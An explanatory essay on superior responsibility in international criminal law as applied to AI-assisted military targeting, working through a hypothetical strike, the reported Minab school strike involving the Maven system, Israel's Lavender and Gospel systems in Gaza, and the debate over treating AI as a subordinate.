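# Who is responsible for harm when AI recommendations pass through a chain of command

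## What is superior responsibility, and where does AI enter a chain of command?

Superior responsibility is a doctrine of international criminal law under which a military or civilian superior answers for subordinates' crimes if the superior failed to prevent or punish them. When the superior is military, lawyers usually call it command responsibility. The doctrine took shape after the Second World War, in trials of officers whose troops had massacred civilians and prisoners, and it assumes an organisation in which some people give orders and others carry them out. Armed forces now also use software that analyses intelligence and recommends whom or what to strike. Officers at several levels then check the recommendation, approve it and act on it. If the recommendation is wrong and civilians die, investigators have to work out which of these officers, if any, committed a crime, and whether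 anyone above them answers for it.

In a hypothetical case, an army keeps a database of phone records, intercepted messages, drone footage and home addresses. One outdated entry links a phone to a militia member who sold it months ago to a shopkeeper. A model uses the database to rank several thousand people by how likely they are to belong to the militia, and the shopkeeper comes out near the top. The model has no other input, so nothing in its output marks the entry as outdated. An analyst receives the shopkeeper's name, his score and a few supporting records. She confirms that the phone is at the address and writes a short summary. She could open the older files, but she has dozens of other names to review that day. The approving officer, a major, reads her summary and an estimate of how many civilians live nearby, but he does not see the raw records or how the model weighed them. He authorises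 an air strike on the house, which kills the shopkeeper and his family.

Two other parties shaped this strike without looking at the target. The commander, a general, brought the system into use, chose the score above which a name goes to the analysts, and decided how much checking each name gets. She mostly sees daily totals, with an occasional report of a strike gone wrong. The vendor fine-tuned the model, meaning it trained an existing model further for this customer. Its engineers know what data they used and how often the model erred in testing, but they cannot see the live database, which is secret, or how hurried the analysts are.

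Lawyers call this spread of contributions the "problem of many hands". The Essex law lecturer Antonio Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, pairs it with a "problem of many things", in which the system also depends on large, mixed datasets that no single person controls or knows well. Both problems are present here. The analyst could have found the stale entry but had no authority to order or call off the strike, while the general could have slowed the process down but had never heard of the shopkeeper.

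### One's own crime and someone else's

Criminal responsibility depends first on what each person did. Article 25 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, lists the forms it can take. A person may commit a crime alone, jointly with others or through another person; order, solicit or induce it; aid or abet it, which includes supplying the means; or contribute to a group that pursues a common criminal purpose. Suppose the major knew that the shopkeeper was a harmless civilian and authorised the strike anyway. He would be responsible for authorising it, and so would the general if she had told him to do it. The vendor's staff supplied part of the means, but to convict them of aiding and abetting, a prosecutor must show that they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which is hard to show of people who wanted to sell software. Contributing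 to a group's crime is easier to prove, because an intentional contribution is enough if the person knows that the group intends to commit the crime. Coco thinks that this rule may cover a supplier who provides or maintains an AI system while aware that the client means to use it for crimes.

Superior responsibility holds commanders responsible for failing to act when their subordinates commit crimes. In its 2021 factsheet *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation behind the Geneva Conventions, describes this responsibility as indirect, whereas a commander who orders an unlawful act is directly responsible for it. The general in the example need not have ordered or wanted the crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which contains the doctrine, applies "in addition to other grounds" of responsibility, so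 a prosecutor can pursue both kinds of responsibility against the same person.

Superior responsibility requires a subordinate who commits a crime and a superior who could have stopped or punished it but did not. Without the subordinate's offence, called the underlying crime, there is no superior responsibility. A failure to act does not always fall under superior responsibility, because a person can also commit a crime of their own by omission. The ICRC notes that it is possible to kill someone by withholding food, and a guard who starves a prisoner to death commits the killing himself.

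Prosecutors have found superior responsibility useful because a leader's direct involvement in atrocities is often hard to prove. Alessandra Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, describes the doctrine as a fall-back for such cases. She also reports the standing objection that the law holds superiors responsible for their subordinates' crimes, even though a superior who only failed to act is less blameworthy than the people who did the killing.

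### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese forces in the Philippines in the last year of the war. American prosecutors listed 123 acts by his troops. The first was a plan to exterminate much of the population of Batangas Province, with more than 25,000 men, women and children among its victims. The charge alleged that Yamashita had permitted his troops' crimes by failing in his duty to control them, not that he had committed or ordered any himself. According to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*, a military commission of five army officers took up the case on 8 October 1945 and sentenced him to hang on 7 December.

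Yamashita's lawyers argued that this did not violate the law of war, since the charge named nothing he had done. The US Supreme Court, in *United States, In re Yamashita* (1946), disagreed. Chief Justice Stone wrote for the majority that the law of war is meant to protect civilians and prisoners, a purpose that would largely fail if the commander of an invading army could neglect their protection with impunity. A commander therefore has a duty to take appropriate measures "within his power" to control the troops. The majority held only that the charge was valid and that the commission could convict on the facts it had found. It did not weigh the evidence itself. The army executed Yamashita on 23 February 1946.

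In his dissent, Justice Murphy wrote that American forces had spent months destroying Yamashita's communications and breaking up his army, and that the victors were now charging him with "the crime of inefficiency in controlling your troops". The commission had noted these difficulties and convicted him anyway. As Murphy's complaint suggests, the majority opinion was vague about how much real control a commander must have had, and it set no test for what he must have known. Much of the doctrine's later history consists of attempts to supply a test of knowledge.

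The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal had no rule on the subject either, but the ICRC finds a common pattern across the post-war trials. A superior had authority over a subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and could have prevented it but failed to take the necessary and reasonable steps. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 did not address the matter, and states first wrote the doctrine into a treaty in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to those conventions. The ICRC's *Article 86* (1977) says that a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors of penal or disciplinary responsibility if they knew of it, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures against it. Article 87 correspondingly requires commanders to prevent breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them.

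In the 1990s the UN Security Council created criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and for Rwanda. Their statutes used a shorter formula, that the superior knew or "had reason to know". The judges held that superior responsibility depends on effective control, the material ability to prevent or punish crimes by alleged subordinates, and not on formal rank alone. Judges assess that control from the evidence in each case. Political leaders and other civilians can have it too. The ICRC reports that the tribunals measured a commander's responsibility in proportion to the gravity of his subordinates' crimes, but did not treat him as though he had committed them himself.

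The Rome Statute followed in 1998. Customary law also binds states that have not joined the treaties. Rule 153 of the ICRC's study of customary law holds commanders and other superiors responsible for their subordinates' war crimes under the "had reason to know" standard, both in wars between states and in civil wars. The texts differ in wording, and which one applies depends on the court and the country.

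### Article 28, element by element

Suppose instead that the major commits a crime. He knows that some of the names he receives belong to civilians, and he authorises the strikes anyway because his unit has a quota to fill. The general did not order this. Whether she is responsible depends on Article 28.

The International Criminal Court applies one rule to military commanders and people who effectively act as commanders, and another to all other superiors. Lawyers call these rules Articles 28(a) and 28(b), although the court's current edition of the statute numbers them as paragraphs 1 and 2.

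| | Military commander, 28(a) | Civilian superior, 28(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Forces under "effective command and control, or effective authority and control" | Subordinates under "effective authority and control" |
| Knowledge | Knew or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" | Knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes |
| Subject of the crimes | No separate condition | Activities within the superior's "effective responsibility and control" |
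| Failure | Did not take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution | The same |
| Link | "as a result of" a failure to exercise control properly | The same |

The first requirement is effective control, which the general has over the major if she can in practice stop him or have him punished. Courts have developed lists of indicators for deciding this. Her ability to switch off the software is a separate matter, because the major commits the crime in this version of the example and Article 28 concerns her relationship with him.

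Knowledge may be actual or constructive, meaning that the law attributes it to someone who did not know but, on the applicable test, should have known or had reason to know. Courts have differed over how much information a commander must actively seek out. The two paragraphs of Article 28 could treat an unread report differently. If a report on a general's desk shows that the unit keeps killing people with no link to the militia, and she never opens it, a court could well find that she should have known. The superior might instead be a civilian, such as the head of an intelligence agency whose staff select the targets. If he never opened the report and did not know what was in it, he has been careless, but it is hard to claim that he consciously disregarded what it clearly indicated. Targeting organisations mix soldiers, civil servants and contractors, so the paragraph a person falls under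 can affect whether they are convicted.

The third element is the failure to act. Coco explains that the duties to prevent and to punish are distinct, and failing in either one is enough. A general who could have stopped the major does not undo that failure by having him arrested afterwards. In a targeting unit, she could demand a second source for every name, drop the quota, remove the major, suspend the system or send the file to military prosecutors. When the court's appeal judges acquitted the Congolese politician and militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2018, they held that a commander need not use every conceivable measure and cannot be blamed for failing to do what he had no power to do. The ICRC likewise says that command responsibility is not strict liability, so a crime by subordinates does not by itself make their commander guilty.

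The words "as a result of" in Article 28 can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the subordinates' crimes must have resulted from the superior's poor control, so causation must also be proved. On the second, the superior's responsibility results from the poor control, and the phrase adds little. The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, whose statutes lacked these words, required no direct causal link. According to Coco, the question is still controversial for the International Criminal Court, and two of the judges in the Bemba appeal acknowledged this. The causal reading is hard to apply to the duty to punish, because failing to punish a crime after it has happened cannot have caused it. One possible solution is to look for the cause in the superior's poor control before the crime.

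This dispute matters in practice for AI-assisted targeting. Suppose the general never had anyone audit the major's approvals. If causation is an element, the prosecutor must show that an audit would have made a difference. That depends on whether the unit kept logs and what an auditor could have found in them.

Scholars also disagree about what the superior is guilty of. Some would treat superior responsibility as a separate offence of dereliction of duty. According to Spadaro, the prevailing view among judges and scholars is that the superior is responsible for the subordinates' crimes themselves. Coco suggests that if the offence were dereliction, it could develop into a broader duty to take feasible precautions, which could apply where AI systems are involved. He says the law would have to change a good deal first.

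### Four states of mind

Almost everything in this field depends on the mental element, the state of mind that a crime requires. Four terms recur, and the example of an artillery officer with a school in range illustrates the differences between them.

- **Intent.** He shells the school because he wants the children dead.
- **Knowledge.** He wants only to destroy a radio mast on the roof, but he knows that lessons are under way and that the shells will kill pupils.
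- **Recklessness.** He has heard that the school may have reopened. He sees a real chance that children are inside, has no good reason to run that risk, and fires without sending anyone to look.
- **Negligence.** It never crosses his mind that anyone could be in the building, although a reasonable officer in his position would have checked.

An officer is reckless if he sees a risk and takes it anyway, and negligent if he fails to see a risk that he should have seen.

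Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the default at the top of this scale. Unless a rule provides otherwise, a person is guilty only if the material elements were committed with intent and knowledge. The article defines intent more broadly than everyday usage does. A person intends a consequence if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The officer who aims at the mast therefore intends the pupils' deaths under this definition, though whether he has committed a war crime depends on further rules about military targets and proportionate harm. Recklessness does not meet the default, but other bodies of law are less strict, and the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it for the war crime of attacking civilians. Coco notes that negligence is generally not enough for a war crime, because states deliberately set the threshold high.

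Article 28(a) is one of the places where the statute does provide otherwise. Its phrase "should have known" is the language of negligence, so a general can in principle be guilty on a lower mental standard than the major beneath her. But her guilt still depends on a subordinate having committed a crime. In the first version of the example, the major honestly believed that the shopkeeper was a fighter. Under Article 32, such a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it negates the mental element that the crime requires. If both the major and the analyst are innocent for this reason, the general has no subordinate's crime to answer for, however badly she ran the system. This is probably the most serious obstacle to using superior responsibility against careless reliance on AI. An old card index with a wrong address in it would raise the same problem, but a model that produces thousands of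 names makes it much more frequent.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

The software in the example is a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends targets or actions but leaves approval to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Masoud Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* sets out the usual scale for weapons. A human "in the loop" must authorise lethal force, a human "on the loop" supervises the machine as it acts, and a human "out of the loop" gives no input once the machine is activated. A chain of command that uses decision support has a human in the loop, since nothing happens until the major approves.

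Most of the legal debate is about autonomous weapons rather than decision support. Spadaro and Zamani both write about such weapons. Coco discusses four scenarios, and in the only one about a military commander, a general sends an autonomous weapon into a city despite earlier errors. Another scenario is closer to decision support. In it, an intelligence officer oversees a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, and a government then uses the flags to round them up. Diplomacy has also focused on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that a UN conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after opposition from the United States and Russia. The compromise text left open whether any future measures would bind states, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots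 agree to more talks* (2026).

Some arguments from that debate depend on the absence of a human decision, so they need testing before they are applied to AI recommendations. Spadaro's central objection is that superior responsibility holds between people, so a weapon cannot be a subordinate, and that a machine cannot form the mental element of a crime. This objection is powerful for autonomous weapons but has little force in the shopkeeper's case, because there are human subordinates at every step and Coco accepts that a superior can answer for how those subordinates use AI. Spadaro also argues that similar difficulties arise when lawyers try to attribute the crime to a weapon's human operators. That argument does apply to the shopkeeper's case, because the major who trusted the ranking may lack a guilty mind just as the operator does.

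Zamani argues that commanders often lack the technical knowledge to foresee how an autonomous system will behave, and doubts that "should have known" keeps its meaning in such conditions. This worry is weaker for decision support, but it still applies. A general whose analysts review every recommendation can count how many they reject and ask why before anyone fires, without understanding the model's inner workings. But this works only if the analysts really check. If they suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, the rejection rate will look reassuringly low and she will learn nothing from it.

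## How have AI recommendations passed through real chains of command?

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American targeting records still described it that way. American staff were using the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, to plan that day's strikes. The Pentagon investigated the strike but, as of late October, had not published its findings. Most public information comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters, satellite images, and groups that traced the victims.

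### The outdated record

The base belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025, about two months before the strike, shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that some pupils were children of officers who worked at the base and others were local children.

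At least one American analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Los Angeles Times uncovered this, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises its report. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago, but that word did not spread far enough between staffs and agencies, and the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school.

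The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its content by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder adds that officials reviewed the Minab building several times but never updated its entry. Other entries may get no review for years. A former senior defense official says in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialised analysts designate a building long in advance, with layers of oversight, but that nobody may look at it again until someone considers a strike.

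The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article based largely on a Bloomberg investigation, describes a 2018 satellite image that already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, the age of the imagery may not explain the mistake, because someone looking for a school could have recognized one even in the old imagery.

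A separate list might also have caught the error. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected sites. An office called the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was updating them when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the updates, and that people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date.

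### How Maven turns data into a proposed target

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). Palantir, a data-analysis company, makes the present system. Albergotti (2026) explains what it does in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor. The steps, in order, are roughly as follows.

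1. Maven brings satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data into one program. Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, scan the relevant documents and summarise them.
2. The system suggests possible targets. The AI mostly helps with targets that move or that nobody has yet identified. Fixed sites, such as a naval base, usually come from lists that analysts compiled beforehand.
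3. The system helps staff to rank the targets and to work out how to hit each one, including the fuel and munitions they will need.
4. Staff put the plan together by clicking, dragging and dropping. Commanders decide which targets to strike.

Work that once took hours or days now takes minutes. But a wrong record can pass through all four steps if the people using the software assume someone has already checked it. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, according to Erfan, the company added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

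Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose weapons for them. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Erfan writes that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Neither figure shows how many of the strikes began with a suggestion from the software. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a target, because many people were working in parallel and analysts had prepared much of the list in advance.

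### From the target list to the strike

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, believe that the Minab base was a "deliberate target", meaning one that planners select in advance. It probably came from a list that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, has built up over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers normally confirm that each target is still legitimate. If something looks odd, they can request a further check, in which image-analysis software compares satellite pictures in fine detail. The sources could not establish whether anyone requested this check for Minab, but a reviewer who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to do so.

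Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional process that checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the command vetted them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the newspaper that no command has an excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

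According to Erfan, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike, and Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

Reporters have not identified the approving officer or established what Maven displayed about the compound or how long anyone looked at it. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). His belief fits the usual procedure but is not a finding of the inquiry.

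The air campaign began at 9.45 local time. A resident told Amnesty International (2026) that school staff began calling parents at around 10. At 10.15, state media announced that all schools were closing. Many children were still waiting for their parents when the missiles hit. The provincial governor said the strike happened at 10.45, but Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm, cites a surviving teacher who remembered it happening at about 11.16 and an Iranian news site that gave 11.20. The teacher said that a second missile struck less than a minute after the first. According to a Red Crescent doctor, the principal had just moved a group of pupils into the prayer room for safety, and the second missile hit that area too. An Iranian official said there were three strikes on the school. The Associated Press found from satellite images that the attack had damaged at least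 five buildings in the compound.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. Airwars identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and its upper estimate is 168. Iranian state media had also reported 168, but in April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the figure to 156, which includes a six-month-old fetus. A UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) put the toll at 165 or more, Klare at over 170, and Iran's ambassador to the UN at 175 or more, as The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) reported. The lower counts are probably more reliable, because they rest on named individuals and the Iranian authorities had no obvious motive to reduce a number they had already publicised around the world.

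### What caused the error?

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike on the school. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the Tomahawk missile strike (Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*). The Washington Post attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Neither newspaper established what part AI had played, and the two fullest answers since then look incompatible.

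A week after those reports, Albergotti wrote that humans were at fault. His sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. The sources said these people had overlooked subtle changes in the images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented it. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings.

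Bloomberg's September investigation drew on officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists the failures those officials described: outdated intelligence, a misclassified site, too little time, and heavy reliance on AI. Erfan adds that some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

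Both accounts begin with the same outdated record, but they differ on whether Maven proposed the site. Albergotti's sources say the site was on a list that people had compiled, whereas Bloomberg reported, according to EconoTimes, that Maven recommended it. Both could be true, since software can recommend a site because it is on a human-made list. Accounts also differ on whether Claude suggested targets. Albergotti describes it as summarising documents and a long way from being able to make targeting decisions, while The Decoder reports that it suggested the first day's targets.

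The more important disagreement is over whether staff thought AI was already checking their work. Albergotti describes AI as a safeguard that nobody used, while Bloomberg's sources suggest that some staff believed they were using it. If so, Maven contributed to the error without producing any false information, because people checked less when they thought the software was checking for them. This resembles automation bias, except that the staff trusted the absence of a warning. Bloomberg's account deserves more weight here because its sources worked on the inquiry and had six more months of evidence, while much of Albergotti's article describes what reviewers would normally have done. Still, Bloomberg's sources are anonymous officials describing a document that nobody outside the government can read, and even they named AI as only one failure among several. The headline on Erfan's article,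 that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes further than they did.

In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The finding covers the strike on Minab and another on a sports centre in Lamerd, which together killed at least 177 people, as Gritten (2026) reports in *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes*. The investigators concluded that US forces had acted recklessly before both strikes, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal conviction requires. The UN Human Rights Council discussed the findings on 21 September, but the mission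 cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

By the start of July, investigators working on the Pentagon's own report had interviewed service members involved in the strike and finished much of their work, and Central Command was reviewing the findings, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July. In October, Bloomberg learned that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release until after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The report was still unpublished on 23 October,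 and press coverage up to that date mentions no one whom the United States has disciplined or charged over the strike.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In Minab, a human record was wrong and the software did not correct it. In Israel's war in Gaza, software reportedly produced the names, and people were supposed to catch its mistakes. The main accounts, from 2023 and 2024, are by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call.

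The Gospel, one of two systems Abraham described, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that in the 2021 war the system produced 100 in a single day and the army attacked half of them.

Lavender recommends people as targets. Six officers told Abraham in April 2024 that it scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it then searched for people with similar characteristics. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses could raise a person's score. The officers said that, at its peak, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

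According to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that about 90 percent were correct. The army then approved the system for wide use. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, around 3,700 people were listed by mistake, though the sample may not have been representative and the army did not attack everyone on the list. The officers said Lavender's typical errors included sometimes marking police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name. It also marked people whose phone had once belonged to a militant, as happened to the shopkeeper in the hypothetical case.

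One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and handled dozens a day. He felt he contributed nothing except a stamp of approval. Another tool, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked man entered his family home, and the air force often bombed him there. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

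The Israeli military rejected this account and denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom the army may attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. The two sides may both be right on this last point, because an army can have such a rule while officers with dozens of names to clear ignore it. But the accounts contradict each other on whether Lavender scored people, and the military has not released records that would settle the matter.

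Later work supports some of the concern about the data. Human Rights Watch examined the Israeli tools in September 2024 and concluded that they appeared to rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. In February 2025 an Associated Press investigation described an intelligence officer who found about 1,000 high-school students listed as potential militants. The only evidence against them was a spreadsheet of exam candidates with the Arabic word for "finals" in its title. The officer caught the mistake by opening the file, a check that is hard to complete in 20 seconds.

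### Where a person could have stopped the error

If the press accounts are right, people had at least eight chances to stop the strike on the Minab school:

- **The 2019 note.** The analyst, or a supervisor who read the note, could have sent the correction directly to the staff who maintain the target database.
- **Reviews of the entry.** Officials who reviewed the building in later years could have compared the record with a recent image.
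- **The no-strike list.** The Pentagon could have kept enough staff to go on updating it.
- **Target vetting.** Central Command could have ordered this check for every site on the first day's list, if it did not.
- **The pace of the campaign.** Senior commanders could have held back targets whose records nobody had confirmed recently.
- **The use of Maven.** Planners could have asked Palantir whether the software tested for stale intelligence.
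- **The last two days.** Reviewers could have requested a comparison of satellite images or searched for the site online.
- **The approval.** The approving officer could have asked when someone had last confirmed what the building was used for.

In the chain that Abraham's sources describe, the chances came at different points:

- **The training data and the score.** Developers could have removed doubtful examples from the data, and commanders could have set a higher score for marking someone as a militant.
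- **The sample.** Commanders who learned that about one name in ten was wrong could have required independent evidence for each name before a strike.
- **The 20-second review.** The officer could have opened the underlying intelligence, or asked for fewer names and more time.
- **The moment of attack.** The people carrying out the strike could have confirmed that the man was at home and found out who was with him.
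- **After the strike.** The army could have checked whom it had killed and used the answer to correct the system. Abraham's sources said that it usually skipped this step for junior targets in order to save time.

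## Can an AI system be a subordinate under a commander's effective control?

Several of those chances belonged to commanders, who set the pace of the work, the amount of checking and the score above which the software flagged a name. But to convict a commander under the doctrine of superior responsibility, a prosecutor must show that a subordinate committed a crime, and in the shopkeeper's case the analyst and the major may both be innocent. Some lawyers have therefore proposed treating the software as the subordinate. A court that accepted this could hold the general responsible for what the software did, even if no one under her command had committed a crime.

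### What effective control means

A commander has effective control if she has the material ability to prevent crimes, repress them, or submit them to the authorities for investigation and prosecution. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) explains that formal command creates only a presumption of control, which the evidence can rebut. A militia leader with no official rank can also have effective control if the fighters obey him. Even strong influence does not by itself amount to effective control.

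The Bosnian general Enver Hadžihasanović commanded an army corps that benefited in battle from the El Mujahedin detachment, a unit that included foreign volunteers. In 2008 the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that neither this benefit nor the absence of any other commander showed that he had effective control of the detachment. By the same reasoning, a general does not become an AI model's superior just because her army benefits from it and nobody else seems to be in charge of it.

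Several people can have effective control over the same subordinate at once, but a commander must have it at the time of the crime to bear superior responsibility. International courts have held that this excludes anyone who took over afterwards. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree. They think a new commander who learns that a system struck civilians under her predecessor should have to fix or withdraw it. A targeting model may well stay in use after the general who introduced it has left, so under the courts' rule there could be past crimes that no current commander has to deal with.

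### The case for a machine subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias write about autonomous cyber weapons, programs that choose and attack targets by themselves once someone has released them into a network. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed many centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. The facility was not connected to the internet, so the operators could not contact the worm once it was inside.

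They argue that a commander's relationship with such a weapon "resembles and replicates" her relationship with soldiers. A soldier makes his own decisions, but orders, training and supervision limit them. The weapon's programming likewise limits which targets it may attack, where and for how long. The commander controls the weapon by technical means instead of by talking to it, but with both soldiers and weapons she can give instructions, watch what happens, correct mistakes and withdraw them from the field.

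On this account, a commander can have more or less control over a machine. Her control is strong if the program can attack only a few specified targets and she can follow it in real time and abort the operation. It becomes doubtful if the program acts too fast for her, sends her more data than she can read, or operates in a closed network, as Stuxnet did. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a mistake by the weapon does not disprove control. Soldiers' disobedience suggests that their commander does not control them, but in their view a weapon that does something unexpected has still carried out its order and has merely processed the information differently. Only a "rogue" weapon, which pursues a goal outside the commander's framework, would be outside her control.

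The analogy with soldiers is most natural for highly autonomous systems, because they decide a great deal for themselves, but commanders also have the least control over these systems. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that the doctrine faces "serious challenges" when applied to them.

The American lawyers Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, extend the idea to decision-support systems, which they call "digital subordinates". Their main examples are Lavender and the Gospel. They argue that such a system is more than a weapon because it shapes decisions within the chain of command, especially when an officer spends 20 seconds on each name. Commanders traditionally have three duties towards subordinates, and Scharf and Bazzy adapt each of them:

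- **Training.** The commander must make sure that developers design, test and update the software so that it complies with the law of war.
- **Intervention.** She must have the system monitored in real time and be able to override or halt it.
- **Discipline.** Punishing software makes no sense, so this duty applies to the people behind it.

The proposal is attractive because military commanders can be guilty under the lower "should have known" standard. If the model is a subordinate, that standard applies to their supervision of it. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of a kind. They believe judges could adopt all this without a new treaty or giving AI legal personality. They are wary of treaty negotiations because governments might use them to weaken the existing rules.

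### The case against

Spadaro starts from the wording of the law. Additional Protocol I requires commanders to supervise members of the armed forces and "other persons under their control", and Article 28 of the Rome Statute refers to "forces" and "subordinates". The judges who confirmed the charges against Jean-Pierre Bemba described an informal commander as someone who controls "a group of persons through a chain of command" (quoted by Case Matrix Network, an online collection of criminal case law). Spadaro concludes that effective control is a relationship between people. She considers a weapon a tool, however complicated it is.

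She also explains why armies rely on this relationship. When an officer delegates authority to a sergeant, the sergeant becomes responsible for using it lawfully, and the officer remains responsible for supervising him. A weapon cannot take on responsibility, so an officer who uses one has not delegated authority to anyone. Legal training also assumes that soldiers have common sense and a basic morality, and that the threat of punishment will deter some of those who lack that morality. Spadaro cites a study in which staff of the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. That may explain why "subordinate" seems a natural word for such a system, but it does not change the system's legal status.

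Spadaro next argues that commanders cannot punish an AI system, since they cannot court-martial a program or send it to a prosecutor. Effective control is the ability to carry out a superior's duties, so she reasons that someone who can never carry out some of them lacks effective control. She also compares AI systems with companies, which some countries prosecute. A fine or the loss of a licence affects a company's managers, whereas deactivating a weapon hardly serves retribution or deterrence.

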